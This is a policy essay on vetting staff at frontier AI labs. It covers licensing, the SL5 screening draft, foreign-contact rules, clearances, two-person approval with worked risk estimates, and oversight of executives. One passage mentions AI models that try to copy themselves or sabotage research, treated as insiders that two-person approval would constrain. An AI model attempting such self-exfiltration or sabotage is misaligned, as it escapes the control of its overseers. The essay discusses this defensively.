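Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, argues that people should need a licence to build commercial AI products, as doctors need one to treat patients. She is mainly worried about bad work, such as the hundreds of AI tools developers rushed out during the Covid pandemic, which reviewers found useless or harmful. Under her plan, engineers would complete standard training and prove their competence. A federal board would set technical and ethical standards and could suspend or expel anyone who broke them. Victims of careless work could sue for malpractice.

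Sharma would also make one person responsible for each product. In 1981 a walkway collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people, and the lead engineer argued that someone else should have caught the mistake. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approved the design was responsible for all of it. If one named engineer were responsible for a model's safeguards, that engineer would have a strong reason to check every change colleagues made to them.

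A licence would also help engineers refuse orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them badly, because the doctor could lose their licence. Sharma wants AI engineers to be able to refuse on the same grounds when a manager tells them to skip safety work.

A licence like this would do little to prevent theft. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets, would have passed any test of training and competence. The licence might also not cover the most sensitive work, because Sharma would exempt research labs, comparing their staff to doctors who study new treatments without seeing patients. A frontier lab both does research and sells products, so an engineer training an unreleased model might not need a licence until the company decided to sell the model.

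The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. Texas became the first state to do so in 1998, according to NSPE (2018), a society of professional engineers that helped create a national exam in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, dropped the exam after April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam that many good programmers weren't prepared for. A bigger reason was probably that hardly any software jobs required the licence.

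That failure doesn't refute Sharma's proposal, because her licence would be compulsory. But it suggests that an exam designed around older branches of engineering would suit AI badly. Sharma accepts that building a profession could take years, and that the state medical boards she uses as a model are short of staff and money and often fail to enforce their standards.

An oath would be a lighter version of screening. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, an article by a doctor in TIME, proposes one named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. An oath might strengthen the resolve of people who already mean well, but it would not stop a thief. A compulsory oath could also exclude people of conscience, as Illinois's oath excluded the pacifist Clyde Summers.

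### Vetting graded by access

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed scheme for lab staff. It is a first draft, which security staff from several labs helped to shape. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, a research institute, defined in 2024. A lab at that level should be able to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of up to $1 billion. No lab has reached SL5 yet, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that runs the project.

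Under the draft, the lab assigns each post one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but limited to sources a company can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the lab also interviews the employee and their referees about character and reliability. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than the government used to review clearances.

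Obligations also increase with access. Staff at the third level and above report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth level and above report their travel. People with custody of the weights accept restrictions that continue after they leave, and the lab monitors their work on its systems most closely.

Grading screening by access makes sense because the harm someone can do depends much more on what they can reach than on their past. The weak point is the questionnaire for everyone, which would collect sensitive information from people who could do little damage. The version of the rule in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* avoids this by leaving out the questionnaire and concentrating on people with unescorted access to the isolated systems that hold the weights.

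Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". A company cannot search intelligence files, and lying on its form is not a federal crime, as lying on the government's form can be. They leave open whether any lab could vet people well enough alone. *Open Questions*, the task force's list of unresolved problems, includes how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and whether labs can monitor staff closely in states with strict privacy laws. A separate document covers how to judge people's screening answers, and a scheme's fairness depends mostly on those rules.

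Khawam and Schnabel propose something similar in Just Security, starting from export controls. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government sanctions lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help build weapons, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous vetting. Ordinary staff would face less screening than under the SL5 draft, which is an advantage because so little evidence supports the questions.

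### Foreign staff and California law

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to judge foreign employees on their conduct and contacts. There is a precedent in American arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from certain technical data. A company can instead screen for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, business ties, or continuing contact with their agents or citizens.

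This is fairer than a ban, but it doesn't remove the problem. An engineer who phones their parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. At a lab where many researchers come from China, the test could flag most of them for having families, and it would reveal very little about any of them. Questions about money, job offers and work for foreign officials would flag far fewer people and relate much more closely to what a spy would do.

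Labs can also break the law by being too strict. Federal immigration law forbids most employers from discriminating against permanent residents and some other groups because of their citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company's export-control checks put unnecessary demands on non-citizens. Some employees will need an export licence whatever the vetting finds. Khawam and Schnabel expect that labs may have to exclude Chinese citizens from tests that try to get weapons information from a model, but not from all work with models.

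The arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies bugging a conference room, has increased pressure to screen staff by nationality, a cruder test than character. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that a defence executive and a prominent investor had renewed calls to favour American citizens. OpenAI staff worried that the government would press the company not to hire foreigners. An OpenAI official had estimated in April that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, so a lab that favoured Americans would give up a lot of talent.

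California's law on background reports is a smaller obstacle than its critics suggest, because its notice and permission rules do not apply when employers order a report because they suspect misconduct. The law therefore mainly affects routine checks.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the state's rules for a few defined posts. A bare recommendation would create the problem the Supreme Court addressed in *Greene v. McElroy*, where an engineer lost his clearance on evidence he could not challenge. The problem might be worse at a lab, because the government could say the lab made the decision, and the lab could say it only followed advice.

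### Clearances run by the government

The SL5 Task Force thinks that a formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance, though it might need new legal authority. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to protect AI systems. The government's advantage is narrow. It may know that a foreign service has approached a particular engineer, which no lab could find out by itself, but its questionnaire predicts no better than a private one.

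Requiring a clearance would be a clumsy way to use that knowledge. Only US citizens are normally eligible for one, so the requirement would shut out many researchers the labs depend on. Clearances also exist to protect classified information, and model weights are not classified unless the government classifies them.

Political use is the greater danger. Since January 2025 President Trump has revoked the clearances of critics, lawyers and former officials by name. If AI researchers needed clearances to work, a president could end a researcher's career by revoking theirs, and the courts might refuse to review the decision. Threatening the clearances of a few important engineers could also put pressure on their employer. The government already raised staffing in a dispute with Anthropic in March 2026, when the Pentagon's chief technology officer told a court that the company's reliance on staff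 with ties to China was one of the department's concerns about it.

The government's handling of AI models is another reason for caution. Labs are now supposed to let officials test their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the process at first ran without published criteria, and the White House said it would keep the finished framework secret. A writer at Semafor suggests, more charitably, that officials are still working out how to test the models and have little to hide. Although that would be a reasonable excuse for a new way of testing software, it would be a poor one for character screening, because people could lose their jobs.

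Sharing information is a better use of the government's advantage. Agencies could warn a lab about a specific approach or a false identity, and the lab would decide what to do under its own published rules. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 already allows agencies to help willing companies with vetting. The employee could still appeal to the lab, though agencies would sometimes bar the lab from revealing what they had told it.

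### Screening, access limits and the two-person rule

To illustrate how much each measure might achieve, suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 200 can reach the weights or change the safeguards. Suppose also that one person in 1,000 is a serious threat, and that the lab's screen catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

If the lab screens everyone, it can expect to catch four of its five threats and wrongly flag about 500 people, a tenth of its workforce. If it screens only the 200, it wrongly flags about 20. Either way, about one in 126 flagged people is a threat.

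The chance that at least one of the 200 is a threat is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the lab fills all 200 posts with people who pass the screen, each has about a one in 4,500 chance of being a threat, and the chance that at least one of them is falls to about 4%. Screening the other 4,800 employees does not reduce it further.

If the lab adopts a two-person rule, so that nobody can copy weights or change safeguards without a second authorised person's approval, an insider needs an accomplice among the 200. Even without screening, the chance that the group contains two or more threats is only 1.7%, and they would still have to find each other.

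| Measure | People wrongly flagged | Chance that insiders could take the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 18% |
| Screen all 5,000 | 500 | 4% |
| Screen the 200 | 20 | 4% |
| Two-person rule only | 0 | 1.7% |
| Two-person rule, and screen the 200 | 20 | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, the two-person rule does more than the screen and wrongly flags nobody. The assumptions are generous to both measures. No screen in the studies of lawyers or doctors came close to catching 80% of offenders while flagging only 10% of other people. Bad reports from medical school caught 39% of offenders and flagged 19% of other people. A screen with those rates would reduce the 18% only to 14% and would wrongly flag 38 of the 200.

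The two-person rule depends on the second person paying attention. An NSA employee let Edward Snowden use their credentials, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google's door while Ding was in China. If approvers approve one bad request in five, the rule alone leaves a risk of about 5%, slightly more than the screen alone leaves. Using both lowers the risk to about 1%. A good screen would therefore be worth having as a second layer, especially if the lab could not rely on its approvers.

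Thiergart and colleagues suggest making the rule harder to evade by requiring at least one approver from the most thoroughly vetted group and splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone. The US government guidance they quote advises rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights, which would slow a theft even if both approvers were spies.

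Approval by two people would not stop an engineer from remembering a training method or hiding a recorder in a meeting room, and a reviewer could easily miss a subtle change to training data. These gaps are the best argument for checking some people outside the 200, though access limits and searches would also help. Unlike any character test, the two-person rule can also restrict AI models. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as another kind of insider, and a model that needs a person's approval faces the same barrier as an engineer.

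The example's rate of one in 1,000 probably overstates the threat. In the 1990s, about two of the roughly four million Americans with clearances are known to have started spying each year. Over twenty years, that comes to about one in 100,000. The rate at frontier labs could be higher, because they may attract more attention than the average government office and many spies go undetected, but nobody knows whether it is close to one in 1,000. At one in 100,000, only about one flagged person in 12,500 would be a threat, and refusing posts to everyone flagged would be very hard to defend.

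### What would transfer from a character licence

Identity checks would transfer best, because a lab can confirm who an applicant is before hiring them. Only applicants who lie about their identity fail, so these checks raise few of the problems that judging character does.

Checks for foreign influence would transfer to an AI lab if the lab asked specific questions and repeated them. In September 2026, weeks before his arrest, Alfozan said on a podcast that he belonged to a group of Saudi engineers who advised Saudi organisations, including the state social insurance agency. A rule that staff must report work for foreign governments would have covered this, though it is not evidence of spying. A lab could then have asked about the work and decided whether it conflicted with his job. Asking only at hiring would miss offers that come later, as Ding's did.

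A record of proven misconduct has the best statistical support of any character evidence. Financial advisers with a past misconduct case were about five times as likely as the average adviser to have a new one. AI labs compete for the same people, so one lab could easily hire someone whom another had dismissed for copying files. Labs could copy the system used by British banks, which must ask a candidate's recent employers for standard references that cover findings of misconduct. Banks must also correct a reference they have given if they later learn something that changes it. Regulators' guidance expects them to be fair to the employee, which normally means letting the employee comment on an allegation before they report it.

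AI labs would need a stricter rule about what goes on the record. Only a few companies do frontier research, so a single entry could end a career, and OpenAI has dismissed safety researchers over disputed claims that they mishandled confidential information. Only findings by someone independent of the employer should count. This rule would exclude some useful information, since Chicago's unproven complaints against police officers predicted lawsuits as well as the sworn ones did.

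Continuing review would also work at an AI lab, because insiders who do harm usually start after years in the job. It is useful for noticing a change, such as a sudden debt, a new foreign business or unusual downloads, and asking about it. Nuclear reliability programmes move people to other duties while a problem lasts. An AI lab could similarly suspend someone's access to weights without cutting their pay, which would also make staff more willing to report their own problems.

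Finally, a lab can already cut off an employee's access, but it lacks a bar's power to keep someone out of the whole field. A licence would add this power, and fear of losing a career should deter more people than fear of losing one job. But it would have the least effect on the people labs most want to stop, because someone who sells model weights to a foreign government or leaves to found a company abroad no longer needs an American licence.

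### Why "good character" transfers worst

A broad judgement of character would have the same problems at a lab as it has had in bar admissions. It predicts little, and the people applying it can interpret it however they want. At a lab, those people would also work for the company, whereas bar examiners have no employer to protect. A lab's vetting team might have to judge the character of an engineer who had just told a regulator that the lab was hiding a dangerous test result.

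The warning signs that security staff look for make this worse. The government guidance in the SL5 draft notes that "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues have preceded some insider crimes, and suggests using personnel records to decide whom to monitor more closely. The evidence for this is thin. Disgruntlement was the main motive of only 15% of American spies who started after 1990, and nobody has counted how many loyal employees are just as unhappy.

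A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe might complain to her manager, argue with the team that wants to release it, write to the board and ask outside experts for advice. In a vetting file, she would look disgruntled, in conflict with her colleagues and careless with confidential information. A vetting officer could sincerely mark her as a risk, and an executive who wanted her gone could use the same file, without either of them mentioning her views on safety.

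Asking staff whether they would ever break confidentiality on principle would work the same way. A lab could treat even a refusal to answer as a lack of candour, as bar committees did with questions about communism. Only employees who answered no would keep their access, whether or not they meant it.

The guidance does warn that using personnel records raises privacy concerns, and says that lawyers should take part, but lawyers who work for the company are a weak protection for its critics. California passed a law in 2025 that stops the largest AI developers from punishing some staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. It covers only staff who assess catastrophic risks, and only some disclosures. Someone who loses access to sensitive work because of a confidential risk score may also never learn that there was anything to challenge.

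Labs can avoid most of this by judging acts instead of character. If a lab says an employee copied 500 files to a personal account, she can dispute it and a reviewer can check it against a log, whereas "shows poor judgement and divided loyalties" is an opinion. Disclosures made out of conscience would still cause hard cases, because a researcher who shows a confidential document to outsiders has done something specific. But the argument would be about whether she was right to do it, and she could defend her decision.

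### Who would screen founders and chief executives

All these schemes leave out founders and chief executives, who can replace whoever vets them. The two-person rule gives little protection against them if the second person is a subordinate they can fire for saying no.

Boards are supposed to supervise chief executives, but this has already failed at one AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, but whether or not the board was right about his honesty, it could not enforce its judgement.

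In Britain, outside regulators screen senior bank managers under a regime that Parliament created after the financial crisis and that began in 2016. A bank cannot appoint a chief executive until regulators approve the person as "fit and proper", a test that covers honesty, competence and personal finances. Each senior manager also has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks must check each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are still fit for their jobs.

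Jes Staley's career is a fair test of the regime. Regulators approved him as chief executive of Barclays in 2015. In 2018 they fined him £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had hired, but he kept his job. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior posts in finance for misleading it about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. His initial approval gave no warning of either problem. The power to punish him later did work, though slowly, and the fine for going after a whistleblower came from regulators outside the bank.

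The written responsibilities would be the most useful part for AI labs to copy. If one named executive answered for the security of the weights and another for a model's safeguards, neither could later say that a lapse was someone else's job, and nobody would have to guess at their character. Requiring a regulator's prior approval is riskier, because "fit and proper" is about as vague as "good moral character", and a president who disliked an AI company could use the regulator's veto to choose who ran it. Letting an independent tribunal remove a leader after finding specific misconduct would be safer.

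American arrangements are much weaker than Britain's. In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). But a founder who controls the votes can replace the board. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would instead put federal examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models but would stay out of business decisions. With that access, they could check whether the chief executive follows the same rules on model weights as everyone else.

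Without waiting for a law, a lab could have its head of insider security report to independent directors as well as to the chief executive. It could also ensure that when an executive asks for access to model weights, the second approver is someone that executive cannot fire.

### Safeguards for any scheme

Any scheme needs written criteria that limit what reviewers can do. Even *SEAD 4*, which sets the criteria for government clearances, calls the result "an overall common sense judgment", according to *The Whole-Person Concept*, an article for people seeking clearances. A lab should therefore also list what its reviewers may not count against anyone, including political opinions, nationality alone, medical treatment, safety complaints and contact with regulators.

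People who lose access should get written reasons that are specific enough to answer. This is hardest when the reasons come from an intelligence agency. British courts deal with secret evidence in some immigration and terrorism cases by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and argues for the person affected. The advocate usually cannot discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, but this is still better than a recommendation that nobody can question.

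An appeal should go to a panel with a majority from outside the company. The lab could suspend the employee's access to model weights at once, since a delay might be disastrous, and keep paying them until the panel decides. A wrong decision would then do the employee much less harm, so it would be more reasonable to act on weak evidence.

Outside reviewers should look at patterns as well as single cases, because it is hard to prove that one researcher lost access for criticising the company. It is much easier to compare how often people who have raised safety concerns lose access with how often colleagues in similar posts do. A lab's own staff could make this comparison, but few people would believe them if they reported no problem.

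Error rates are the hardest safeguard to provide. In the example, a lab that screened its 200 most sensitive staff would flag about 20 people and expect to catch 0.16 threats. Six such labs together would expect to catch about one, so no single lab could measure how well its screen finds them. Labs could still publish how many people they screened, flagged, cleared on review and removed, and how many won their appeals. They could also have two reviewers assess the same files independently and publish how often they disagreed. Frequent disagreement would mean that decisions depended more on the reviewer than on the employee, which a lab could learn within months.
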